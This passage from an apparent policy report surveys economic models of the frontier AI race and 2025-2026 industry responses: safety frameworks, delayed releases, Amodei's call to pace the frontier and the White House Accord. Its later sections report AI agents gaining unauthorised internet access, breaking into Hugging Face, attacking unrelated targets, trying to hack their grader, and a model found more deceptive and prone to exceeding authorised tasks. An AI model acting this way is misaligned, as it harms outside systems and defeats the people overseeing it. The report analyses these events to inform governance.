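Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule then reduces the risk to 3.8%, and the contest explains less of the gap, 69% if it is removed first and 44% on average. The larger part of the problem is then that developers ignore the harm to one another. Gan considers 25% a cautious lower case, but surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, the contest is not needed to explain why developers spend half their compute on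 research.

Adding developers makes the race faster in the 75% scenario. Two developers spend 11% of their compute on research and face a 53% risk, while four spend 95% and face an 81% risk. Each newcomer brings its own compute, unlike the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. These figures also assume that the number of developers doesn't affect the total danger at a given speed. If each newcomer adds its own danger, developers may spend a smaller share of their compute on research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one developer to five.

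### What a minimum safety share achieves

A government could require every developer to use a minimum share of its compute for safety. The next table gives Gan's results for the 75% scenario.

| Required safety share | Racing developers' research share | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

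Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% reduces the risk by 21 percentage points, but developers undo part of the benefit by racing faster. If they had kept research at 50%, the risk would have fallen to about 46%. The White House Accord of September 2026 covers safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so developers could undo part of its benefit in the same way.

Gan's model probably exaggerates this response because it leaves out revenue during the race. Its developers can put 25% of their compute into safety and 75% into research, leaving none for customers. Real developers need customers to pay for their chips, so they would have less room to speed up, and a minimum safety share might work better than it does in the table.

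The response also suggests that a safety requirement would work better alongside a limit on capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, examines a single developer whose regulator controls how compute is divided among safety research, capability research and serving customers. The regulator can increase safety compute by taking it from customers, which leaves capability research on schedule, or from capability research, which slows that research down.

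Suppose the developer moves compute from customer services to safety, especially in the early months, and customers lose 11.5% of the value they would have received during the period. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the milder scenario. Early safety work helps more because the knowledge it produces protects every later stage. Letting the regulator also cut capability research, with a delay of at most 12 months, would lower the chance of catastrophe by less than one further percentage point.

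Whether safety compute should come only from customer services or partly from capability research depends on how much compute customers would receive once capability research ends. Slowing research also postpones that day, when its chips become available for other work. If customers would then receive more than about 64% of the developer's compute, they lose a lot from the delay, and it is better to take the safety compute from them now. If they would receive less, capability research should contribute too. Its contribution should also increase as the safety programme grows, because each further cut to customer services does more harm than the last.

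Yoshua Bengio and other researchers proposed in 2024 that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use. If a developer divided its compute as in Gan's scenario, that share would be about 18% of its total compute instead of 5%. Enforcing it would be difficult. Outsiders can detect large amounts of compute, but they would find it much harder to tell safety research from capability research, and some legitimate safety work also makes models more capable.

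### Publishing every discovery

Gan finds that complete openness would slow developers to the same pace as a common rule. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, they would all work from the same frontier, so speed would no longer help anyone win the prize. Each developer's research would also advance every other developer's AI and so increase the danger to all of them. A developer deciding whether to speed up would then weigh the danger and the benefit in the same proportion as the industry as a whole.

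Openness therefore removes both forces. Developers spend 0.33% of their compute on capability research on average when only the contest is removed, and 0.06% under full publication.

In practice, a developer that publishes six months late keeps a six-month head start, so part of the contest remains. Developers also keep some research private, and publishing a model's weights doesn't reveal all the methods that produced it. Findings that American companies publish would reach Chinese rivals too, which Gan's model leaves out. Gan also treats catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so the calculation omits the risk that criminals or hostile governments would misuse the published methods.

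Openness also has to be enforced, because a developer that secretly withholds a discovery while everyone else publishes gains the kind of lead that openness was meant to remove. Developers could still get ahead of one another in capability if they published only their safety findings or reported only how much compute they spend on safety.

### The price of compute

Governments can also influence the split between speed and safety through the price of compute, for example with taxes or subsidies. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety:

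performance = B × (performance compute)^β

odds of no disaster = A × (safety compute)^α / performance^θ

A and B measure how productive each kind of work is, and α (alpha) and β (beta) measure how quickly results improve with more compute. θ (theta) measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster are 4 to 1, an 80% chance. If compute becomes cheaper and the developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance, that chance rises to 83% when θ is 0.5. When θ is 1.5, it falls to 77%, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes.

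For identical developers, more expensive compute makes the race safer only if θ is greater than α / β. A tax on chips would therefore help if performance outpaces safety work, and do harm if it doesn't. There is far less research on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does, so we don't know which case applies to frontier AI.

If a subsidy for one developer is large enough, no rival can compete, and the developer can afford to spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy may only provoke rivals into cutting corners on safety. Jensen and colleagues find that where safety becomes much harder as performance rises, it is better to subsidise the more productive developer than its weaker rival, because a wider gap takes pressure off the leader. Where higher performance makes safety only slightly harder, subsidising the weaker developer can be better, though this depends partly on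 whether the loser can also cause a disaster.

In the model, a government subsidy to the more safety-conscious company reliably makes the race safer only if the rival thinks safety is far easier than it is and only the winner can cause a disaster. When the companies' attitudes to safety differ only slightly, the subsidy often makes the race more dangerous, because the less careful rival cuts its own precautions to keep up.

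Jensen and colleagues tested these claims on many combinations of numbers but did not prove them. The result about large subsidies also depends on the assumption that the value of winning is fixed. A company that wanted more powerful AI for its own sake might spend the subsidy on further capability research, even if it faced no rival.

Export controls raise the cost of compute for Chinese developers, so they work like a subsidy for American ones. The model therefore supports the same caution about only moderately effective controls as Stafford and colleagues' model.

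### When competition delays a release

Competition doesn't always make developers release their products too early. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) consider two companies that can each release an AI now or test it first and perhaps release it later. A release reveals whether the AI is safe. If the two systems are similar, it also reveals a lot about the rival's system, so each company may prefer to let the other take the risk of releasing first.

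The following example uses their equations with invented numbers. The two companies' systems are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 45% chance that they are unsafe. The whole market is worth 100 in each of two periods, and an unsafe release costs 200, which the companies share if both have released. Testing catches 65% of unsafe systems. A company that releases a safe system first keeps 60% of the market after its rival releases too. The table gives one company's expected profit.

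| Company's choice | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | −2 |
| Wait | 22 | 1.5 |

Each company earns more by waiting, whatever its rival does, so both wait and earn 1.5 each. They would have earned 10 each if both had released immediately.

With other numbers, the same model produces a race to the bottom. Suppose testing catches every unsafe system and the first company keeps 90% of the market. If both wait, each now earns 27.5. But if a company expects its rival to release immediately, it earns 10 by doing the same and only 5.5 by waiting. Both may then release untested systems because each fears that the other will.

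Choi and colleagues find that early releases are more likely when the first company gains a larger advantage and when the two systems are more alike. As the chance that a system is unsafe rises, the companies go from releasing too early to waiting too long, judged by their joint profits. At still higher risk, they wait whether or not they cooperate.

In the model, testing first is usually better for the public when the harm to society is large, even if the companies would earn more by releasing immediately. The model assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe AI after one period and prevent further harm. This is plausible for a chatbot that gives bad legal advice, but not for an AI that has escaped human control. The incentive to let a rival go first is therefore likely to matter most for ordinary product failures.

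Competition can also increase spending on preventing such failures. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models businesses that build competing products on the same AI model, such as travel agencies with chatbots. These businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profits, because fewer accidents lower their costs and give them an advantage over rivals. The company that supplies the AI model may invest too little, because these customers keep part of the benefit. The paper excludes catastrophic risks, for which the supplier's precautions matter most.

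## When rivals can hold back without a treaty

In many of the models so far, each developer chooses its precautions once, so it can't reward a rival for slowing down or punish one for speeding up. Real developers revise their plans all the time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two companies that can respond to each other and shows when self-interest alone would lead them to hold back.

### Two companies and a safety threshold

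Each company chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the total distance it has covered. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Once that company is above it, a disaster could end both companies' profits at any moment, and the risk may grow as the company gets further above. Pausing above the threshold does not immediately remove the danger, because existing models stay dangerous until the threshold catches up.

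A company's profit depends on both capabilities:

profit = exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

Here α (alpha) measures how much a company gains from its own progress, and β (beta) how much it loses from its rival's. If α is 2 and β is 1, an advance of 0.1 raises a company's own profit by about 22% and lowers its rival's by about 10%. Suppose also that g is 0.5, so safety advances at half the companies' top speed. Pacing then means advancing at 0.5, level with the threshold.

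### The two cutoffs

If both companies race, each one's profit grows at a rate of α − β, which is 1 per unit of time. If both pace, it grows at half that rate. Pacing together therefore costs each company 0.5 in growth but removes the danger, so it is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 0.5:

lower cutoff = (1 − g) × (α − β)

The upper cutoff concerns a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. By slowing to the speed of safety, the leader gives up (1 − g) × α of its own growth, which is 1 in this example. The rival's progress hurts it either way. But as long as the leader stays ahead, slowing down removes all the danger, because only the most capable company's position matters. If the hazard is above 1, the leader gains by slowing down even though its rival won't:

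upper cutoff = (1 − g) × α

When the hazard rises with distance, the comparison uses the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally profitable.

| Effective hazard | Outcome for companies that start level on the threshold |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Permanent pacing fails, because either company would gain by racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Both may race or both may pace, depending on what each expects |
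| Above 1 | Pacing can last, and a plan to race in every situation is no longer stable |

Between the cutoffs, both companies prefer pacing. The value of a profit stream that starts at 1 is

value = 1 / (discount rate + hazard − growth rate)

With a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing together is worth 1 / (3 − 0.5) = 0.4 to each company, while racing together is worth 1 / (3 + 0.9 − 1) ≈ 0.345. But neither company can bring about mutual pacing on its own, because the best response to a rival that always races is to race. For the same reason, a company that paces for as long as its rival does can credibly threaten to race forever if the rival stops.

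Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, because matching its speed means giving up less growth. If g rises to 0.8, they fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a hazard of 0.9 is above both. This is a more hopeful result than the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues described, in which safer technology gave countries an incentive to deploy more dangerous versions. But the companies in this model can't speed up safety research, so it does not show whether they would fund it.

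### When a leader waits for a follower

Suppose the leader is on the safety threshold and the follower is 0.1 behind. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races while the leader keeps to the speed of safety. The follower catches up after 0.2 units of time, and then both pace together. The follower races because catching up raises its profit and adds no danger while it is behind.

With a hazard of 0.9, waiting is worth 0.370 to the leader if both companies pace afterwards, compared with 0.345 for racing from the start. If the follower keeps racing after it catches up, waiting is worth only 0.340. The leader will therefore give up its lead only if it expects the follower to slow down once they are level.

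The leader also won't wait long. In the model, a leader on the threshold waits for a follower that is up to 0.29 behind and needs up to 0.59 units of time to catch up. If the follower is further behind, the leader races, because its position is almost the same as if its rival never slowed down.

So a small capability gap makes restraint easier in this model, but Armstrong and colleagues found that a leader takes more precautions when its lead is large. Their race has a finish line, and a leader that is sure to cross it first gains nothing from extra speed. In this model there is no finish line and every advance adds profit, so a leader always has a reason to go faster. Which model fits the race between companies depends partly on whether Anthropic is right that AI development is an ongoing contest.

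### Too far beyond safety to stop

A leader far above the safety threshold would have to pause for a long time before it was safe. During the pause, its profits would stop growing, its rival would catch up, and it would still be in danger. If it raced instead, it would also be in danger, but its profits would grow.

In the example with a hazard of 0.9, two companies that are level pause only if they are less than about 0.06 above the threshold, a gap that safety closes in 0.12 units of time. If they are further above it, they race forever. Greater danger raises this limit only slightly. It is 0.17 at a hazard of 5 and falls back to 0.15 at a hazard of 10, because at that level of danger companies don't expect to survive a long pause either.

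If this is right, rivals can hold back without a treaty only if they start before capability gets far ahead of safety. After that point, a government would have to stop them. Nobody has measured where today's models stand relative to that point.

The conclusion depends on how much danger comes from existing models and how much from building new ones. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume the opposite, that all the danger comes from advancing the technology. Under that assumption, stopping ends the danger at once, however far the companies have gone.

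### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

Companies use new models internally before they release them. In an extension of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each model stays hidden for a fixed period before release, and until then it earns no profit and creates no danger.

Suppose both companies have agreed to pace, but one secretly starts to race. Its rival finds out one lag later, when the first of the faster models comes out. The rival then starts racing too, but its faster models take another lag to appear. In the meantime the cheat builds up a lead in released models, and it keeps that lead because both companies are now racing.

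With the same values as before, the calculation has four steps:

1. Pacing is worth 0.4.
2. During the lag in which only the cheat releases faster models, its profit grows at 2 − 0.5, or 1.5. If this lasted forever, cheating would be worth 1 / (3 + 0.9 − 1.5), or 0.417.
3. Once both companies release faster models, profit grows at 1 instead of 1.5. Cheating with a lag of L is therefore worth 0.417 − 0.072 × exp(−2.4 × L), where 0.072 is the difference between 0.417 and the 0.345 from racing together.
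4. Cheating is worth exactly 0.4 when exp(−2.4 × L) is 0.232, which gives a lag of about 0.61.

Pacing survives only if the lag is shorter than 0.61 units of time. At that limit, a company that cheated would gain a lead of 0.30 and make about 36% more profit than if the two companies had raced side by side. The next table repeats the calculation for other hazards and adds the largest gap at which a leader on the threshold would wait.

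| Constant hazard | Value of racing together | Largest gap at which the leader waits | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.364 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | 0.333 or less | Any | Any |

The unit of time has no fixed length in months, so a company can't use these figures to work out how soon it must disclose a model. The figures do show that companies need the quickest disclosure when the danger seems only just high enough to justify pacing. Racing also remains an equilibrium at any disclosure lag, so even immediate disclosure doesn't guarantee restraint.

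The paper suggests that companies could commit to revealing internal progress, for instance by having outside evaluators such as METR work inside them. This would shorten the lag only if the evaluators could tell rivals or the public what they found, not just the company they were examining.

### When information helps and when it harms

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing a rival's capability often raises the risk, but developers in that model can't respond to each other. When companies can respond, they gain less from cheating if their rivals find out quickly. A company can learn from a benchmark score how close its rival is without learning whether that rival has started to speed up.

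*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a model of a race between two countries, predicts that reliable verification would calm the early part of the race, because a country that can see its rival is years from finishing has no need to hurry. Near the end, a country might learn from the same verification that it is about to lose, and it might deploy an unsafe system before its rival can finish.

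Information also works less well when companies don't trust each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a company can't restart once it stops, and its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. In one example, if the delay averages more than 15 units of time, both companies may race until disaster strikes. Neither wants to stop first and fall behind while its rival carries on unaware.

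The paper then adds the possibility that a rival would never stop. Under the equations for the same example, if each company sees only a 10% chance that its rival is willing to stop, both may still stop immediately when the average delay is 2. If the delay falls to 1.25, they always race to disaster. If it falls to 0.5, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium.

A moderate improvement in transparency does harm here because each company wants proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself, and it now loses less by waiting for that proof. If both wait, neither stops. With still faster detection, a company can safely stop first because a willing rival will follow almost at once. This suggests that companies with little trust in each other might do better to stop on an agreed date than to wait for one of them to go first.

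### How long countries have to respond

No court could enforce a pause agreed between two governments, so it would last only as long as each preferred it to racing. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how much time each would have to respond if the other secretly resumed development.

In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind the leader but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up takes longer than the lag because the follower gets most of its early progress, 81% in the example, from the leader's discoveries. As the gap closes, the follower has less left to learn from the leader and has to rely on its own slower research. The 81% is calculated from the assumed six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time, not measured.

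Each country values the agreement at 2.5, an open race at 1.0, and a secret advance that succeeds at 3.2. A 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating, because the expected value of cheating is then 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, which is no better than the agreement. But a shorter response time requires more intensive monitoring to keep the same chance of catching a cheater, and neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement. With Gan's figures, the agreement needs a response time of at least 6.9 months.

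The follower's catch-up time shrinks even if both countries comply, because their stocks of chips keep growing during the pause. If compute doubles every six months, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. The agreement stops being self-enforcing after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

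A smaller compute gap also makes the agreement harder to keep. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, which is less time than the agreement requires. A leader is more willing to wait when the capability gap is small, but it has less time to respond to cheating if the follower has nearly as much compute. By this reasoning, the large American lead in compute would make a pause with China easier to sustain, if China were willing to accept one while behind.

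Stafford and Trager also find that the gap affects whether an agreement can be self-enforcing. When the rewards for leading are high, the deal they study, which exchanges shared discoveries for restraint, prevents a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large.

The monthly figures depend on invented payoffs and on the assumption that even a temporary lead is decisive. In Gan's example, a follower that cheated from the first day of a 36-month pause would overtake the waiting leader, but the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts. If only reaching that level first mattered, the follower would gain much less by cheating.

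### Two models of self-interested states

Two other papers reach nearly opposite conclusions about whether countries would hold back out of self-interest. Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in each country's interest. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a "suicide region", in which countries deploy dangerous AI even though they expect to lose by it.

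A country that pauses in Roussel and colleagues' model can still win, because a pause there works like slower, completely safe development. The country pauses if the harm from a disaster, as a multiple of the value of winning, is greater than

W × k × chance of losing − 1

W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and the chance of losing is the country's chance if it and its rival make the same choice. In a race where small leads matter a lot, k is about 5.2 if the rival pauses and 19.7 if it races.

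The capability gap affects whether rivals can hold back by changing each country's chance of losing. With a winner-takes-all prize, evenly matched countries each have a 50% chance of losing. If the leader is ahead by 0.2, its chance of losing is 12% and the follower's is 88%. The table shows the outcome in each case.

| Harm from a disaster | Evenly matched | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 | Both race | Both race |
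| 1.4 to 1.6 | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 1.6 to 3.6 | Each pauses only if the other does | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 3.6 to 8.9 | Each pauses only if the other does | Both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause | Both pause |

A gap can therefore make it easier or harder for both countries to pause, depending on how large the harm is relative to the value of winning. If the harm is 5 times the value of winning, evenly matched countries need to trust each other to pause, but with a gap of 0.2 they both pause without trust. If the harm is 3 times the value of winning, evenly matched countries could agree to pause, but with the same gap the follower races regardless. By racing while the leader pauses, the follower raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The overall chance of disaster is then about 6%, compared with 15% if both race.

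A smaller advantage for the winner makes pausing easier. If that advantage (W) falls from 1 to 0.7, evenly matched countries can agree to pause once the harm reaches 0.8 times the value of winning, rather than 1.6 times.

The suicide-region paper models two countries with no capability gap between them, where the first to deploy advanced AI takes most or all of the prize. Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, and there is a 20% chance of a disaster that would cost each country 400. The country that deploys first expects 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 − 10, which is a loss of 10. The other country gets none of the prize but still suffers from any disaster, so it expects a loss of 80. Each would rather lose 10 than 80, so they compete to deploy first.

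With these numbers, deploying first beats coming second whenever the prize is worth more than 12.5, but deployment is profitable only if the prize is worth more than 112.5. The suicide region lies between these two values. If the harm from a disaster doubles to 800, the upper limit rises to 212.5 and the lower one doesn't change. A worse disaster therefore widens the region without making either country more cautious, because both expect to suffer it whoever deploys.

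A country's confidence in its own safety work makes the problem worse. If it thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 70% chance, deploying first reduces its expected loss from a disaster by 40. That is more than the cost of deployment, so it would deploy first even with no prize.

This reasoning assumes that if one country waits, the other will certainly deploy, which the paper justifies by treating the race as already under way. But if the rival would wait too, a country that waited would lose nothing, which is better than an expected loss of 10. Both countries could then hold back if each trusted the other, as evenly matched countries can in Roussel and colleagues' model.

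The models also differ on whether waiting makes anyone safer. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that pauses and wins causes no disaster, so if the harm from a disaster is large enough, a country may choose to pause even while its rival races. In the suicide-region model, waiting only lets the rival take the same risk.

The papers agree that sharing the prize would help rivals hold back. In the suicide-region example, guaranteeing the second country a quarter of the prize would raise the lower limit from 12.5 to 25, and an equal split would remove the incentive to deploy first.

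Roussel and colleagues' assumptions are more plausible when a race has years left and countries can still change course. The suicide-region model better describes the final weeks before a deployment that neither side expects the other to call off. But a government convinced that its rival will never stop may act from the start as if those final weeks had already begun.

Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people assume, and cite surveys, open letters and new government safety institutes as signs of growing concern. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it would be safe. The evidence the group cites shows that researchers and the public are worried, but it doesn't show that governments consider a disaster several times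 worse than losing the race. President Trump's rejection of a slowdown in September 2026 suggests that at least the US government, one of the two that matter most, doesn't see a disaster as that much worse.

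## What developers have done under competition

The race models predict that a company that falls behind will speed up, that a leader with a narrow margin will take few precautions, and that rivals may hold back together if each expects the others to do the same. We can compare these predictions with what companies did in 2025 and 2026, though nearly all the evidence comes from the race between American companies.

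### Speeding up when rivals gain

In November 2025, Google released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's best model on many benchmarks. About two weeks later, according to The Information and the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Altman postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health agents so that more people could improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

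This fits the prediction that a company works harder when it loses the lead, but it isn't evidence of recklessness. Altman postponed commercial products, not safety work, and OpenAI said it had been developing GPT-5.2 for months.

The evidence about testing is more direct. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to check OpenAI's o3 model before its planned release, whereas testers had six months with GPT-4. OpenAI had no close rival while preparing GPT-4, but by 2025 it had several. Competition is an obvious explanation for the change, though not the only one. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and a company that releases a model every few months can't spend six months testing each one.

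The New York Times later found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Competition may have caused this too, but managers also ignore warnings in industries where companies aren't racing.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

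Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and the precautions they will take. All three leading companies have made some of these precautions depend on what their rivals do. They revise the frameworks often, so a description of one may soon be out of date.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 says that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

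Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause. If a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because doing so would add little to the total risk. It promised to acknowledge the danger and press the American government to act. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and, Time magazine reported, dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. It would now delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

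The new condition resembles the result of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader has more room to take precautions than a company with no lead. But when two companies are level, each can reasonably say that it is not the leader, so a promise with this condition would not bind either of them.

Anthropic later suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI development, according to Scientific American. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that a company that pledges to slow down only if every rival does will never have to keep the pledge, because at least one rival won't slow down.

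### Models held back

Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release from February to June 2026. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. If so, Anthropic gave up part of its lead to be cautious. But the size of the lead is Anthropic's own estimate, and holding back a release doesn't necessarily slow research. Anthropic was already using a version of Mythos in its tests of AI research in April.

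In August, OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release of its next model, Astra, while it strengthened its safeguards. The month before, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's AI agents had gained internet access they weren't supposed to have and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra might reach a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI later concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without a person directing each step.

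In September, OpenAI shelved a follow-up model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, reported that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

At the time, OpenAI led one of the main capability indexes and Google led another, so OpenAI was not far ahead. It gave up a release even though its rivals were close enough to benefit, which the simplest race models would not predict. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in November, but OpenAI caught up later that month by releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, so the visible setback was a few weeks.

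Commercial caution could also explain the decision, so a company with no concern for catastrophic risk might have shelved the model too. Business customers do not want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and another hacking incident so soon after the last one would have been very damaging. Basu reports that Altman also put off OpenAI's stock market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions".

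### The call to pace the frontier

These separate delays became a public argument about the speed of the whole industry when Amodei published an essay on 12 September 2026. He wrote it partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and partly because of the Hugging Face incident, in which agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

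Sharma notes that Anthropic's review of past tests had found three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic scientist, had just resigned, warning that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they might not be able to control.

Amodei did not propose to stop training models. He wanted an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, to be used for alignment research, security and testing. His plan had three steps:

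1. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for its rivals.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need the government's help, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
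3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express describes four levels within the third step, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One intermediate level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Amodei also wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and stop Chinese companies from distilling American models.

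The order of the steps fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which companies can sustain pacing only if they quickly discover a rival that cheats. Evaluators would come first because a promise to slow down is worth little if nobody can check it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that voluntary standards would work better with permanent evaluators in place. But he considered regulation the most effective method because it would also bind companies unwilling to cooperate.

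### Support from rivals

Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would accept evaluators with employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" and reshared his suggestion that competitors review one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the "right path forward" and linked it to his July proposal for an industry standards body, which would test models and might eventually coordinate a slowdown.

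These replies show that the leaders of four competing companies were willing to endorse restraint in public, but not that all four would accept a particular limit. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and Musk's three-word reply didn't commit him to anything specific. Agreeing is also easier when each company can blame government inaction for not slowing down.

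### Objections from Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected a slowdown, called fears about AI a "hoax", and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In response, The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit.

The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, saw the plan as an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter essay. Amodei's support for chip controls made this objection easy to raise, because he was asking China to trust an American slowdown while asking Washington to preserve the American lead.

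The New Indian Express uses the model by Roussel and colleagues to analyse this conflict. It places the plan in the region where the leader pauses while the follower races, and argues that a shortage of chips will not persuade the follower to stop. In the model, the follower stops only when it considers a catastrophe bad enough. By that reasoning, sharing evidence about dangerous incidents with Beijing would do more to encourage restraint than tightening export controls. But Amodei might reply that the controls are meant to protect the leader if persuasion fails.

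### The charge of commercial motive

Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei published his essay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that competition can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was ahead at the time. If everyone slows down equally, the leader is more likely to stay in front.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that established companies can afford expensive rules that would crush companies that have yet to reach the frontier. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". An exemption that let companies agree on when to train models might help them avoid competing in other ways. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that a costly race to build the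 largest models may be a poor sales pitch.

Public support for pacing is not enough to establish a company's motive. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company can do better when all of them pace than when all of them race, so a purely selfish company and one worried about catastrophe could make the same proposal. Slowing down when rivals had not agreed to do the same would be more informative about a company's motive.

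### An accord without a speed limit

The American government responded with a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Executives from Microsoft and other companies attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

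The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord's one-page text. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether the models hack systems without permission. An internal team must check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator must assess it independently. A committee of the board must receive the results and make sure the company fixes any problems.

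Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed at a meeting on 3 December to dates for carrying out the accord. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring alignment. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have a board committee review compliance by then.

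The Accord sets no limit on how fast companies may improve their models or how much compute they may use, and it gives auditors no power to stop a training run. It therefore addresses the fear that rivals will cut their internal controls, but not the fear that rivals will get ahead by training sooner. Gan's model suggests that companies might use the added safety as a reason to go faster.

### Evaluators inside the companies

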